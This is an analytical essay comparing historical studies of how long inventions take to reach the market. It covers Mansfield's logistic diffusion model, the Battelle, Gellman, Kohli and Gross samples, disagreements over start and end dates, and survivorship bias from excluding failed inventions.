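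This measure counts a firm as soon as it starts using the innovation, so a railroad with one diesel locomotive and a hundred steam engines counts as having adopted the diesel. Converting the rest can take just as long. Metcalfe reports that Mansfield, in a later study of thirty randomly chosen railroads, found that more than 70 percent took over eight years to switch completely to diesel, and 10 percent took over fourteen.

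Mansfield assumed that the fraction of non-using firms that adopt an innovation in the next year depends on how many firms already use it, how profitable it is and how large an investment it requires. As more firms adopt the innovation, the others can more easily find out whether it works and what it costs, and they face more competitive pressure.

Let *p* be the share of firms that have adopted. With a few simplifications, the fraction of holdouts that adopts in a year is *φp*, where *φ* is a constant for each innovation. Since the holdouts are a share 1 − *p* of all firms, *p* grows at the rate

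d*p*/d*t* = *φp*(1 − *p*).

Suppose *φ* is 0.5. When a tenth of the firms have adopted, about 5 percent of the holdouts follow in the next year, which is 4.5 percent of all firms. When half have adopted, 25 percent of the holdouts follow, or 12.5 percent of all firms. When nine-tenths have adopted, 45 percent of the holdouts follow, but so few remain that this is again only 4.5 percent of all firms. Adoption therefore starts slowly, speeds up until the halfway point and then slows down. Plotted over time, the share of firms that have adopted forms an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve.

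The model also implies that the twelve innovations spread at very different rates. In an industry with *n* firms, the time from the first adopter to the halfway point is ln(*n* − 1)/*φ*. With twenty firms, reaching that point in 1 year requires a *φ* of about 2.9, while reaching it in 15 years requires about 0.2. Growth from 10 to 90 percent, Grubler's measure of diffusion, would take about a year and a half in the fast case and 22 years in the slow one.

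Mansfield estimated *φ* for each innovation and then tried to explain the differences. More profitable innovations spread faster, and those that required a larger investment spread more slowly. According to Metcalfe, these two factors together accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation. The durability of equipment, the growth of the adopting firms and the business cycle did not improve the explanation. Mansfield also tested a version of the model that included chance, and the data seemed consistent with both versions.

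That is an impressive fit, but with only twelve cases, a couple of explanatory variables can fit well partly by chance. The sample also contains only innovations that spread widely. A machine that three firms tried and the rest ignored would have no date at which half the industry had adopted it. This selects for success more strictly than Enos's sample does, since the inventions in his sample only had to reach the market.

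Metcalfe's main objection is that *φ* need not stay constant while an innovation spreads. Suppliers improve the innovation as they gain experience, and the makers of the older technology often improve theirs in response. The makers of the new equipment may also be unable to produce it fast enough to meet demand. So an innovation's profitability and its spread affect each other. Enos's refining processes show how large later improvements can be.

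Mansfield and Lynn disagreed somewhat about whether diffusion had become faster. Lynn found that it had sped up considerably between the early twentieth century and the interwar years, but only slightly more after 1945. Mansfield, by the Commission's account, found "only a slight and unclear tendency" toward faster diffusion.

By 1975 Mansfield thought diffusion was perhaps the best understood part of technological change, and the part where forecasting worked best. People had already used his model to forecast the spread of numerically controlled machine tools. He was much less confident about technological forecasting in general. In his chapter for Kelly and colleagues, he called most of the common techniques crude and complained that nobody had measured their track record.

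### Why a firm may wait

Profitability and the size of the investment also matter to the first firm that considers introducing an invention. The firm has to decide when to introduce it as well as whether to, and waiting can be better even if the invention would already make money. Demand may grow, a better material may become available, or another firm may take the risk first. But the firm earns no profits from the invention while it waits, and a competitor may get ahead.

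Once the firm begins development, it also has to decide how much to hurry. The 1975 chapter describes how finishing sooner makes a project more expensive. The cost of saving time depends on the size of the firm and of the technical advance it is attempting.

An invented example shows how the trade-off could determine the lag. Suppose a firm can develop a product in three years for $10 million, or take longer and spend less. The table adds the development cost to the profit lost by taking longer than three years, ignoring interest.

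| Development time | Development cost | Total if each year of delay loses $1 million | Total if it loses $2 million | Total if it loses $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 4 years | $7 million | $8 million | $9 million | $11 million |
| 5 years | $5.5 million | $7.5 million | $9.5 million | $13.5 million |
| 6 years | $5 million | $8 million | $11 million | $17 million |

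The firm should take five years if delay is cheap, four if it is moderately expensive and three if it is very expensive. The technical problem is the same in all three cases, so a lag partly reflects how badly someone wanted the product.

Firms can save time by overlapping the stages of the work, as Jersey did with the fluid process. Mansfield's chapter gives averages for innovations in chemicals, machinery and electronics. The prototype or pilot plant stage was the longest, at about half of the total time, and the overlap between successive stages equaled 38 percent of the total.

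Overlapping the stages is risky because the later ones cost the most. Prototypes, tooling and manufacturing facilities accounted for about two-thirds of the total cost. A firm that orders its tools before testing the prototype may have to pay for them twice. Research is usually cheaper, even when it is slow. In chemicals, it went on for 62 percent of the total time but accounted for only 17 percent of the cost.

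The share of time taken by each stage also differed a great deal between industries. Applied research took only 11 percent of the time in machinery and 13 percent in electronics. So when an idea is workable but still needs years of applied research, a chemical product will probably take longer to reach commercial use than a machine. Enos's small chemical group nevertheless had shorter lags than his mechanical one, perhaps because his dating rule left out much of the applied research.

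Firms sometimes finish developing a product but don't sell it. Research executives at eighteen major firms told Mansfield and a colleague that their own projects' chances of success at each stage would be 10 to 25 percent higher if marketing and production made better use of the research. The executives had an interest in saying so, and marketing and production people often replied that the researchers chose projects too far removed from the market.

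Failure is common at every stage. In several chemical and drug firms, about 43 percent of projects never reached technical completion. The firms did not commercialize about 45 percent of the completed projects, and about 62 percent of the commercialized products were not economic successes. Out of 100 projects, then, about 57 reached technical completion, 31 reached the market and 12 succeeded economically.

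An average lag covers at most those 31 projects. They were ordinary company projects, while the Commission was writing about major discoveries, which may have better or worse odds. Even so, the figures make its forecast less useful than it sounds. The important products of the next ten years may already be in development, but so are many more that will fail, and the two are hard to tell apart in advance.

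### From academic research to the market

Mansfield published an average lag of his own much later, in *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991). He surveyed 76 major American firms in information processing, electrical equipment, chemicals, instruments, drugs, metals and oil. The firms accounted for about a third of these industries' sales in 1985. He asked their research executives which of the products and processes the firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 had depended on recent academic research.

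An innovation counted as dependent on recent academic research if, without that research, the firm could not have developed it or would have done so at least a year later. About 11 percent of new products and 9 percent of new processes met this standard. For products, the share ranged from 1 percent in oil to 27 percent in drugs.

For these innovations, Mansfield measured the time from the academic finding to the first commercial introduction. If an innovation needed several findings, he started from the last one. The mean was about 7 years. It was 6.4 years for another group of innovations, which firms could have developed without the research but only at much greater expense.

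This interval ends at the same point as the invention-to-innovation lag but starts at an academic finding instead of an invention. The finding may come years before the invention, if a firm still has to think of a use for it, or after it, if someone already has the design but lacks a necessary piece of knowledge. Measuring from the last finding gives a shorter interval than measuring from the first.

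Mansfield also counted only research from the fifteen years before an innovation reached the market, so no lag in his study can be longer than that. The limit made sense because he was estimating the economic return on academic research. At an interest rate of 20 percent, a dollar of benefit twenty years from now is worth only about 3 cents today. Ignoring very slow cases therefore made little difference to his estimate, but a study of how long inventions take to reach the market has to include them.

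Applying the same limit to Enos's thirty-five innovations removes the six that took more than fifteen years and lowers the mean lag from 13.6 years to 7.4. Because the limit alone would produce a difference of that size, Mansfield's mean of 7 years is not evidence that innovation had become twice as fast since Enos's time.

The lag also varied between firms, and larger firms took longer. Mansfield's regression predicts a lag of about 6 years for a firm with $1 billion in sales and 9.5 years for one with $10 billion, with almost 6 years more if the firm was in the metals industry. Size and being in the metals industry together explained less than a third of the variation between firms. Each firm reported one mean for all its qualifying innovations, and some of these means were only approximate, so the study cannot show how much the lag varied between individual innovations.

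An earlier study by Aaron Gellman, which Mansfield cites, found an average of 7.2 years for innovations based on academic research between 1953 and 1973. Gellman had no fifteen-year limit, so the limit may not have shortened Mansfield's average much. But Gellman's average is probably based on few cases. In the industries Mansfield studied, only about 7 percent (eight or nine) of Gellman's 121 innovations came from inventions conceived at universities.

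## Battelle's nine innovations and later measurements

Four later studies timed other sets of innovations. In 1973 the Battelle research institute published nine case histories written for the National Science Foundation, and Klein reprinted their dates. Aaron Gellman's consulting firm dated about 500 innovations for *Science Indicators 1974* (1975), a report by the National Science Board, which governs the foundation. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) covered household goods such as dishwashers and televisions. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) covered thirteen technologies, from the car to solar power.

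| Sample | Start | End | Cases | Average (years) | Range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enos's wider sample, for comparison | Conception in nearly commercial form | First commercial use or sale | 35 | Mean 13.6, median 8 | 1–79 |
| Battelle | First conception | "First realization" | 9 | Mean 18.2, median 19 | 6–32 |
| Gellman, five countries | First conception | Entry into the commercial market | 492 | Mean roughly 7 | Under 1 to 81 |
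| Gellman, American manufacturers | First conception or proof of feasibility | Entry into the commercial market | 277 | Mean 6.9 to 7.8, depending on the period | Under 1 to 82 |
| Household goods | Last patent filed before launch | Start of substantial sales | 32 | Mean 8.3, median 7.5 | 0–23 |
| Thirteen technologies, first stage only | First laboratory prototype | Market introduction | 13 | Median 18 | 5–37 |
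| Thirteen technologies, both stages | First laboratory prototype | One-fifth of peak use | 13 | Median 32 | 20–69 |

Gellman's study comes closest to repeating Enos's measurement on new cases. The first stage in the study by Gross and colleagues covers a similar interval. Battelle's start and end points are vaguer. The interval for household goods starts and ends later than Enos's, so its average can't confirm or refute his.

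### The pacemaker and the video tape recorder

| Innovation | First conception | First realization | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video tape recorder | 1950 | 1956 | 6 |
| Oral contraceptive | 1951 | 1960 | 9 |
| Organophosphorus insecticides | 1934 | 1947 | 13 |
| Green Revolution wheat | 1950 | 1966 | 16 |
| Hybrid small grains | 1937 | 1956 | 19 |
| Electrophotography | 1937 | 1959 | 22 |
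| Magnetic ferrites | 1933 | 1955 | 22 |
| Hybrid corn | 1908 | 1933 | 25 |
| Heart pacemaker | 1928 | 1960 | 32 |

The standard deviation of Battelle's lags is 7.7 years. Unlike Enos's mean, Battelle's does not depend on a few extreme cases. It is still 16.5 years without the pacemaker, and eight of the nine innovations took longer than Enos's median of 8 years. Three of the nine are new kinds of crop, but leaving those out lowers the mean only to 17.3 years.

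According to Klein, Battelle attributed the gap between the slowest case, the pacemaker, and the fastest, the video tape recorder, mainly to technology. The video tape recorder needed only existing technology, but the pacemaker needed electronics and materials that did not exist yet. This was probably the pacemaker's most serious obstacle, though it also met social taboos and opposition from doctors and others, and the Second World War drew medical resources away from it.

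If that is right, the pacemaker of 1928 was not yet an invention in Enos's sense, because nobody could have built it in anything like its commercial form. Much of the 32 years was spent waiting for other people's inventions. A study that measures from the first conception includes such waits whenever someone has an idea before the technology it needs exists.

The end date can also be late. Enos and Battelle both measured electrophotography, the process behind xerography, from 1937, but Enos ended at the first commercial product in 1950 and Battelle ended in 1959. Battelle probably used the office copier as its end point. Klein's table labels that end point "commercial success", which may not be the same as "first realization".

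Battelle found no evidence that the lag was getting shorter. The three innovations completed since 1960 averaged 19 years, and the six earlier ones averaged 17.8. But the three later ones took 9, 16 and 32 years, so their average is very weak evidence about a trend.

### Gellman's 500 innovations

Gellman's firm started with 1,300 major innovations from the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada that entered the market between 1953 and 1973. An international panel of experts rated their technological, economic and social importance, and the firm kept the top 500. These include lasers, integrated circuits, weather satellites and double-knit synthetics, as well as two of Battelle's cases, the pacemaker and the oral contraceptive. The National Science Board left out the few Canadian innovations, leaving 492.

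For innovations of 1963–73, the mean lag was 3.6 years in Japan, 5.6 in West Germany, 6.4 in the United States, 7.3 in France and 7.5 in Britain. The American mean had fallen from 8.4 years in 1953–62, and the British mean had risen from 5.1. Weighting the countries' means by their numbers of innovations gives roughly 7 years for the whole sample. The Board warned that the figures for countries other than the United States rest on few cases. Japan, for example, had only 34 innovations in the whole sample.

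Gellman's mean of seven years is half of Enos's mean but close to Enos's median of eight. At least one lag of about eighty years raised Gellman's mean, so the typical innovation in that sample probably took less than seven years. This makes it hard to defend ten to fifteen years as the usual lag for major innovations after the war.

The sample has some advantages over Enos's besides its size. Inclusion depended on when an innovation reached the market, so even an old invention could qualify, as the longest lag shows. The experts chose the cases for their importance, whereas Enos chose his for how easily he could find their dates. Also, 91 percent of the innovations came from inventions made in the same country, so delays in moving ideas abroad can't have added much to the average lag. Such delays may have lengthened the lag for polyethylene in Klein's table.

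Its main weakness is that readers can't check it from the Board's report, which gives neither the individual dates nor a median. The report also defines the starting point in two ways. One chapter defines an invention as the "first conception" of the innovation, and another as roughly the moment when someone first determines that the idea is technically feasible. Those could be decades apart for something like the pacemaker. A smaller discrepancy is that the longest lag is 81 years for the whole sample but 82 for a subset of it.

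The measured lags may also depend on who supplied the dates. The innovating firms reported how radical each innovation was and where its technology came from. If they also dated the inventions, many may have counted from their own first work on the idea and ignored earlier work by others, which would shorten the measured lags.

The end point has the opposite problem. Some innovations went to a government customer before they entered the commercial market, so their lags run past the first real use.

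#### Was the lag still falling?

The Board looked more closely at 277 innovations by American manufacturers. The mean lag was 7.8 years for those introduced in 1953–59, 6.9 for 1960–66 and 7.2 for 1967–73. The Board cited a suggestion that federal regulation was partly responsible for the increase in the last period.

Differences this small hardly need an explanation. With about ninety innovations in a period, a single lag of 82 years raises the mean by about 0.8 years, nearly the whole gap between the highest and lowest of the three means. The share of innovations that firms rated as radical breakthroughs also fell, from 35 percent in 1953–59 to 18 percent in 1967–73. If breakthroughs take longer, that alone should have lowered the mean somewhat.

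In the same discussion, the Board printed Lynn's averages and cautioned that intervals from different studies are usually not strictly comparable. The innovations in Lynn's post-war group reached the market in 1945–64, overlapping with Gellman's first two periods, but their mean interval is about twice as long as Gellman's. Much of the difference is probably due to Lynn's earlier starting point. Gellman's 7 years fall between Lynn's 5 years for post-war commercial development and his 14 years for the whole process.

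The lag in Gellman's data varied most clearly by industry. In each period it was shortest in the industries that spent the most on research relative to their size, such as electrical equipment, chemicals and instruments, and longest in those that spent the least. The Board took this to mean that research-intensive industries turn inventions into products more quickly.

The age of the field could also produce this pattern, as it could in Lynn's data. Unlike steel and paper, electronics was too new in 1965 to have many old inventions that were still unused.

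### Less famous inventions

Gellman's panel picked the most important innovations it could find, and Battelle's nine were also major. Ordinary inventions seem to reach use sooner. Martens (1991) reports on two samples of Soviet inventions, whose average time to first use was 3.7 years in the late 1960s and 3.5 years in the late 1970s. Earlier studies had found that more than half of inventions in the United States and West Germany reached use in little more than a year.

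These figures can't be used to test Enos's because they come from a sample of ordinary inventions, which will contain many small improvements that a factory can adopt as soon as someone thinks of them. But the figures are a reason not to apply the lag of a major innovation to inventions in general.

Pesticides are an intermediate case. Klein cites an industry study of compounds that the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency registered in 1974–75. On average, chemists had discovered them 97 months (about eight years) earlier. The last 42 months ran from the manufacturer's first petition for an experimental registration to full registration. Animal feeding studies alone took two and a half to three years. DDT, which came out before such rules existed, took only three years.

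### Waiting for substantial sales

A product can be finished and on sale for years before many people buy it. Kohli and colleagues wanted to measure this delay, which they call "incubation time". It begins when development is essentially complete, so it covers a later stage than Lynn's incubation period, which ends before commercial development begins.

They illustrate it with the zipper. The first patent dates from 1893 and the patent for the modern version from 1913, but sales did not take off until the 1930s. Enos's lag runs from 1891 to 1918, so it overlaps the period between the 1913 patent and the growth in sales by only about five years.

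Kohli and colleagues chose 32 durable goods that had succeeded in the United States. They dated each invention by the last patent filed before the launch, and each launch by the first year of substantial sales data. The interval between the two averaged 6.1 years for small housewares, 9.2 for major appliances and 9.6 for consumer electronics. They gave the overall median as 7 years, though the intervals in their table have a median of 7.5. The standard deviation is 5.8 years.

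| Product | Start | End | Interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric knife | 1963 | 1963 | 0 |
| Trash compactor | 1970 | 1971 | 1 |
| Fluorescent lamp | 1934 | 1938 | 4 |
| Microwave oven | 1945 | 1955 | 10 |
| Black-and-white television | 1927 | 1939 | 12 |
| Personal computer | 1962 | 1975 | 13 |
| Video cassette recorder | 1958 | 1975 | 17 |
| Room air conditioner | 1911 | 1933 | 22 |
| Dishwasher | 1889 | 1912 | 23 |

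The interval for the fluorescent lamp is four years here, compared with 79 in Enos's table. Both studies date first commercial use to 1938, so the entire difference arises because this study counts from a 1930s patent and Enos counts from Becquerel's tube.

Kohli and colleagues used the last patent to get a conservative estimate. But this rule makes the interval depend on how often firms file patents. A company that keeps patenting small improvements until the launch will appear to have had no delay. Some of the dates are also hard to believe. The personal computer's 1962 date is about nine years before the first commercial microprocessor, so it can't mark the completion of the machine that people bought in 1975.

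Enos's lag would not reflect most of the reasons they suggest for slow sales. A small company may not be able to afford advertising, or a large one may hold a product back to protect what it already sells. Cellular phones need transmission towers. Customers may also wait because they expect the price to fall.

Products that took longer to reach the market also took longer to reach peak sales after launch. The correlation is 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but it drops to 0.54 without the dishwasher, which took 49 years to reach its peak. The same obstacles often seem to slow a product both before and after launch. There was no sign that the time to market had become shorter, as its correlation with the year of launch was only 0.02.

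### From prototype to widespread use

Gross and colleagues were interested in climate policy, and a new energy technology reduces emissions only once many people use it. They therefore measured how long each technology took to get from the first laboratory test of a prototype to 20 percent of its peak use. The median was 32 years, with a range from 20 years for the liquid-crystal television to 69 for the car.

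The 20 percent threshold is a compromise between earlier definitions of widespread use, which ranged from 1 to 50 percent of the market. Gross and colleagues think this variation is one reason people disagree about how fast energy systems can change.

They divided the process into two stages, before and after the product's introduction to the market. Each stage has a median length of 18 years. The medians don't add up to 32 because technologies that were slow in one stage were not always slow in the other. Combined-cycle gas turbines, for example, date from 1949 but became widespread in Britain within 5 years of their introduction, after a 15-year moratorium on using gas to generate electricity.

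The first stage is the one that resembles the lag Enos measured, but its median is more than twice as long as his, partly because of how the study dates market introduction. For electricity, it counts only commercial units that supply the grid and leaves out demonstrations and early prototypes.

Solar power shows how much the choice of start and end dates matters. The study gives a first stage of 37 years, from Bell Laboratories' practical silicon cell in 1954 to the German market for grid-connected solar panels in 1991. But Bell had built a panel to power telephone lines in Georgia by 1955, and counting that as the first practical use would give a lag of one year. Scientists had established the underlying effect in the 1870s, so counting from that discovery to 1991 would give more than a century.

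The figures for the car have a similar problem. They imply that it reached the American market in 1908, the year of Ford's Model T, but American companies had been selling cars since the 1890s. This does not affect the total of 69 years, which runs from the 1885 prototype to widespread use in 1954.

The type of technology also matters. The four ways of generating electricity had a median of 43 years from prototype to widespread use, compared with 27 for the nine other products. Power stations last for decades, so they need replacing less often, and engineers need time to scale up new designs. The size of this gap is very uncertain because there are only four electricity cases.

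Newer technologies generally seemed faster, but Gross and colleagues warned that their method might favor newer ones. It counts a technology as widespread once its use reaches 20% of its peak, and if the technology is still spreading, its current level is treated as the peak. If 100 units are in use today and the number passed 20 in 2005, the technology counts as widespread from 2005. If the number later grows to 300, the threshold rises to 60, and the date moves to when use reached 60.

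The study includes only innovations that succeeded, which makes this worse. It dates LED lighting from 1992, so its 2018 paper could not have included LED lighting if it had taken more than 26 years.

The video recorder appears in three of the four studies, with different dates in each. Battelle counts six years, from first conception in 1950 to 1956. Gross and colleagues take 1956 as the year the video cassette recorder was invented. Kohli and colleagues count 17 years, from a 1958 patent to substantial sales in 1975. Those sales came 25 years after Battelle's date for first conception. The 1956 machine was a finished product for television studios, but it was closer to a prototype for families who wanted to record programs at home.

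## Where the studies agree and where they differ

The studies report averages ranging from about 7 to 33 years. The table below lists them with two other collections. *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents* (Haustein and Neuwirth, 1982) gives dates for 182 inventions, from early spinning machines to the microprocessor, including 90 that Gerhard Mensch had already used. The textbook chapter *How Is Science Done?* lists 18 inventions, with times ranging from one month for medical X-rays to 56 years for photography.

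| Study | Cases | Start | End | Mean (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enos, oil cracking | 11 | General idea of the process | First commercial operation | 10.5 | 11 |
| Enos, wider sample | 35 | Conception in nearly commercial form | First commercial use or sale | 13.6 | 8 |
| Klein, chemicals | 20 | Invention | Commercial success, often just the first sale | 10.1 | 8 |
| Klein, Monsanto products | 7 | First conception | Commercial success | 12 | 10 |
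| Lynn, whole sample | 20 | Basic discovery and proof of feasibility | Commercial introduction | Between 20 and 31 | |
| Lynn, post-war group | Part of the 20 | Basic discovery and proof of feasibility | Commercial introduction | 14 | |
| Mansfield, according to the Commission | 12 | "Invention" | "Innovation" | About 14 | |
| Mansfield, academic research | 76 firms | Last academic finding needed | First commercial introduction | About 7 | |
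| Gilfillan | 19 | Conception | Commercial success | | 33 |
| Battelle | 9 | First conception | "First realization" | 18.2 | 19 |
| Gellman | 492 | First conception | Entry into the commercial market | About 7 | |
| Kohli and colleagues | 32 | Last patent filed before launch | Substantial sales | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 | First laboratory prototype | Market introduction | | 18 |
| Haustein and Neuwirth | 182 | First major patent application, or a date from another source | First production or market introduction | 30.2 | |
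| *How Is Science Done?* | 18 | Conception | Realization | 18.9 | 15.5 |

Six of the thirteen means fall within the popular range of ten to fifteen years: both of Enos's, both of Klein's, Lynn's for his post-war group, and the 14 years that the Commission credited to Mansfield. Three means are shorter, at about 7 or 8 years, and four are longer, at 18 years or more. Only two of the nine medians fall within that range, those for the oil processes and the Monsanto products.

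Grubler cites Mensch's typical span of fifteen to forty years, and fifteen years is also the top of the popular range. Grubler says the span came from an analysis of several hundred innovations, though Haustein and Neuwirth put Mensch's 1975 list at 90.

Haustein and Neuwirth's own mean is more than twice that of Enos's wider sample. Their standard deviation is 26.1 years, almost as large as the mean, so some very long lags probably raise the mean, as they do for Enos. In their list the accounting machine took 72 years and the lathe 51, but the phonograph took 10 and conveyor-belt production 7. If the lags follow a log-normal distribution, their median is about 23 years, still nearly three times Enos's median of 8.

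Studies that start from an early event mostly report longer averages, but Gellman's is an exception. His firm measured from "first conception", as Battelle did, but got an average less than half as long, possibly because the two applied the term to very different events.

### One product, several lags

These averages differ because the researchers chose different products and dated them differently. Comparing their dates for a single product removes the effect of product choice.

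Four accounts of xerography start the lag between 1934 and 1937, but their end dates are about ten years apart. Enos and the textbook end it in 1950, giving 13 and 15 years respectively, and Battelle ends it in 1959, giving 22. James Bright's account, which Klein repeats, gives a little over 20 years if the lag ends when sales covered costs and about 25 if it ends with the office copier. All of these dates could be right, because they mark different events.

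For crease-resistant fabrics, Enos and Klein disagree only about the start date. Enos uses 1918, which gives an interval of 14 years, and Klein uses 1929, which gives 3. Enos took his date from the first edition of Jewkes's book, and Klein took his from the second edition or from Alfred Brown's article. Enos credits "company scientists" with the invention, and a team's research program has no obvious moment of conception. Perhaps the work began in 1918 and succeeded in 1929.

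According to Enos, the self-winding watch took 6 years, from John Harwood's invention in 1922 to the first watches from his own company in 1928. Enos took these dates from Jewkes too. The textbook gives 1923 and 1939, a lag of 16 years. Its table lists only the years, not the inventor or firm, so 1939 could be the date of a later and more successful watch. If the lag ends at the first sale, 1928 is the better date.

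Radar is the worst of the four cases because both of its dates are in dispute. Enos, again following Jewkes, dates the invention to 1922, by Guglielmo Marconi, A. H. Taylor and L. Young, and the first commercial use to 1935, by a French radio company. The textbook gives 1907 and 1939. Radar's main early customers were armed forces, so "first commercial use" is not a very natural endpoint, and the 1939 date may simply mark the start of the war.

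The table below shows how much each date contributes to the difference between the lags. For xerography, it uses Battelle's dates for the longer lag.

| Product | Shorter lag | Longer lag | Difference due to start date | Difference due to end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerography | 13 (1937–50) | 22 (1937–59) | 0 | 9 |
| Crease-resistant fabrics | 3 (1929–32) | 14 (1918–32) | 11 | 0 |
| Self-winding watch | 6 (1922–28) | 16 (1923–39) | −1 | 11 |
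| Radar | 13 (1922–35) | 32 (1907–39) | 15 | 4 |
| Total | 35 | 84 | 25 | 24 |

Start dates and end dates contribute almost equally to the differences between the studies' lags, but this depends on which products are compared. The fluorescent lamp has a lag of 79 years in Enos's table and 4 in that of Kohli and colleagues. Including it would add 75 years to the total difference in start dates and nothing to the total for end dates. A historian can always look for an earlier forerunner and so move the start date back, but the end date cannot be earlier than the product itself.

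The end dates above differ mostly because the compilers seem to have counted different events as first commercial use: a first sale, a profitable year, or the appearance of the version of the product that became familiar. Better archives would not resolve this difference in definition.

Two sources can also give similar lags while disagreeing on both dates. Enos has the zipper taking 27 years, from 1891 to 1918, and the textbook has it taking 30, from 1883 to 1913. The textbook ends its count in the year the modern zipper was patented, long before there were substantial sales.

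Five products appear in both Enos and the textbook: nylon, radar, the self-winding watch, xerography and the zipper. The textbook gives a longer lag for every one of them, with a mean of 21 years compared with 14 in Enos. This 7-year difference is larger than the difference between the means of the two full tables, so the textbook's higher average may have nothing to do with which inventions it lists.

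### Shared cases and shared sources

Several researchers arrived at ten to fifteen years, but they worked largely from the same material, so their estimates are not independent. Most of Enos's wider sample and most of Klein's chemical table draw on Jewkes's histories, and the 14 years credited to Mansfield may be Enos's mean. Without these three estimates, the only means between ten and fifteen years are for eleven related oil inventions, seven products of a single company, and the post-war part of Lynn's twenty cases.

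Enos's wider sample and Klein's chemicals have the same median, 8 years, but seven of Klein's twenty innovations are also among Enos's thirty-five. By Klein's dates, those seven have a median of 6 years, and the other thirteen have a median of 11 and a mean of 11.9. The overall medians therefore match partly by luck, since Klein's new cases have a higher median than Enos's sample.

Other lists overlap in the same way. The textbook's dates for hybrid corn, the heart pacemaker and the video tape recorder are identical to Battelle's, so they probably come from Battelle. Two of Battelle's nine cases, the pacemaker and the oral contraceptive, are also in Gellman's sample. Haustein and Neuwirth's list, about half of which comes from Mensch, contains at least fifteen of Enos's products. These include the fluorescent lamp, the gyro-compass and the cotton picker, which have the three longest lags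 in Enos's list and doubtful starting dates.

Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, compared three lists of "basic innovations", meaning breakthroughs such as the railway rather than improvements such as a better horse-drawn car. Mensch's list shared many entries with each of the two later lists, one by Haustein and Neuwirth and the other by the economist J. J. van Duijn, but the later two overlapped only modestly with each other. Kleinknecht's explanation is that both later compilers knew Mensch's list but worked independently of each other. If so, their modest overlap is a better guide to how often two people would choose the same innovations unprompted.

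Studies that use the same cases can still disagree, as they do on xerography. But because the studies share cases, a mistake in one invention's history can reappear in several averages, and treating those averages as independent overstates how much evidence there is.

### The inventions that never reached the market

All of these studies include only successful inventions. According to Kline and Rosenberg, the "overwhelming majority" of inventions recorded at the U.S. Patent Office never went on sale. One of their examples is Thomas Edison's first invention, a machine that could tally votes in Congress almost instantly, which several congressmen told him was the last thing they wanted.

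An abandoned invention has no lag, so researchers cannot correct the average by adding a figure for it. The average measures how long inventions took to reach commercial use, among those that did. Someone with a new invention usually wants to know how likely it is to be on the market by a certain year, and an estimate of that has to include the failures.

In Mansfield's figures for chemical and drug firms, about 31 out of 100 projects reached the market. If those 31 took as long as Enos's thirty-five products, of which 60 percent had lags of less than ten years, then roughly 19 of the 100 projects would have reached the market in less than ten years.

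| Time since invention | On the market | Will reach it later | Will never reach it | Chance of eventual success if still unsold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 31 | 69 | 31% |
| Just under 5 years | 5 | 26 | 69 | 27% |
| Just under 10 years | 19 | 12 | 69 | 15% |
| Just under 15 years | 26 | 5 | 69 | 7% |

Someone who saw only the thirty-five successes would give a new project a 60 percent chance of being on sale within ten years, but the chance is 19 percent when failures are included. Nor could they tell from the successes that a project still unsold after fifteen years has most likely failed. The calculation is artificial because it combines data on company projects and historic inventions, and the success rate for major inventions could be much higher or lower. But any success rate well below 100 percent has the same kind of effect.

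Leaving out failures can also shorten the average lag, if people tend to give up on slow inventions. Suppose half of all inventions would need 6 years to reach the market and half would need 30, for a mean of 18 years. If backers stop funding two out of every three slow ones, the inventions that reach the market have a mean of only 12 years.

There may also be a bias in the other direction, because historians look for the ancestors of successful products. That is how Becquerel's tube came to be treated as the start of the fluorescent lamp. I expect far fewer people have traced the origins of commercial failures such as Edison's vote counter.

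An invention that seems to have failed may later turn out to have been only slow. According to Kline and Rosenberg, scientists had largely finished the basic research for synthetic rubber before the First World War, but natural rubber was so cheap between the wars that there was little reason to make the synthetic kind. The Second World War cut off supplies of natural rubber and raised its price. An observer in 1935 could reasonably have called synthetic rubber a failure, but Haustein and Neuwirth later included it in their list of innovations.

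The surviving cases are still useful for planning on the assumption of success. Klein used them this way when he advised that a manager who takes on a major invention at the laboratory stage should expect to support it for roughly a decade before it makes significant profits. This is sensible advice about how long to support an invention that will succeed, however likely or unlikely success is.

### Does an innovation have a date?

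Kline and Rosenberg make a more basic objection to estimating these lags, calling it "a serious mistake" to treat an innovation as a well-defined thing that enters the economy at a precise date. Most important innovations change so much after their introduction that later versions can matter far more than the original. The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane, for example, was frail and had no economic value. The lag for the jet airliner could be measured to the Comet, which Britain introduced about two years before the United States had a commercial jet, but American jets with better performance soon took the market.

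Some important technical progress has no date, so a list of famous inventions with one date each will miss it. American power stations burned seven pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s. Kline and Rosenberg attribute the drop to a long series of small improvements that few people outside the industry could name, such as hotter boilers, stronger alloys and more efficient turbines.

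The starting point is no easier to determine. Researchers with the same facts about an innovation can choose different origins for it. Dividing the process into stages, as Bright did, does not remove the difficulty. In Klein's summary of Bright's scheme, even the boundary between a full-scale trial and commercial introduction is sometimes unclear, and a change of intent can move it.

I think this objection is right about what the lag means but only partly right about whether anyone can measure it. A short lag does not imply that an invention became important quickly. But when a product has a recognizable first sale, the end date is a matter of fact, as long as everyone agrees to use that sale. For example, Enos, Klein and the textbook all give 1939 as the year Du Pont started selling nylon.

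By 1974 there were many case studies of innovation, but their samples were mostly small and unrepresentative. They mixed innovations that affected the whole economy with changes in how one firm made its products. Nearly all the studies looked back from a known outcome, which makes the process seem more rational and orderly than it was. Gomulka, in *Major time trends cross sectional tendencies stylized facts*, adds that studies based on firms usually cover only those willing to cooperate. This could affect surveys like Mansfield's, which depended on answers from research executives.

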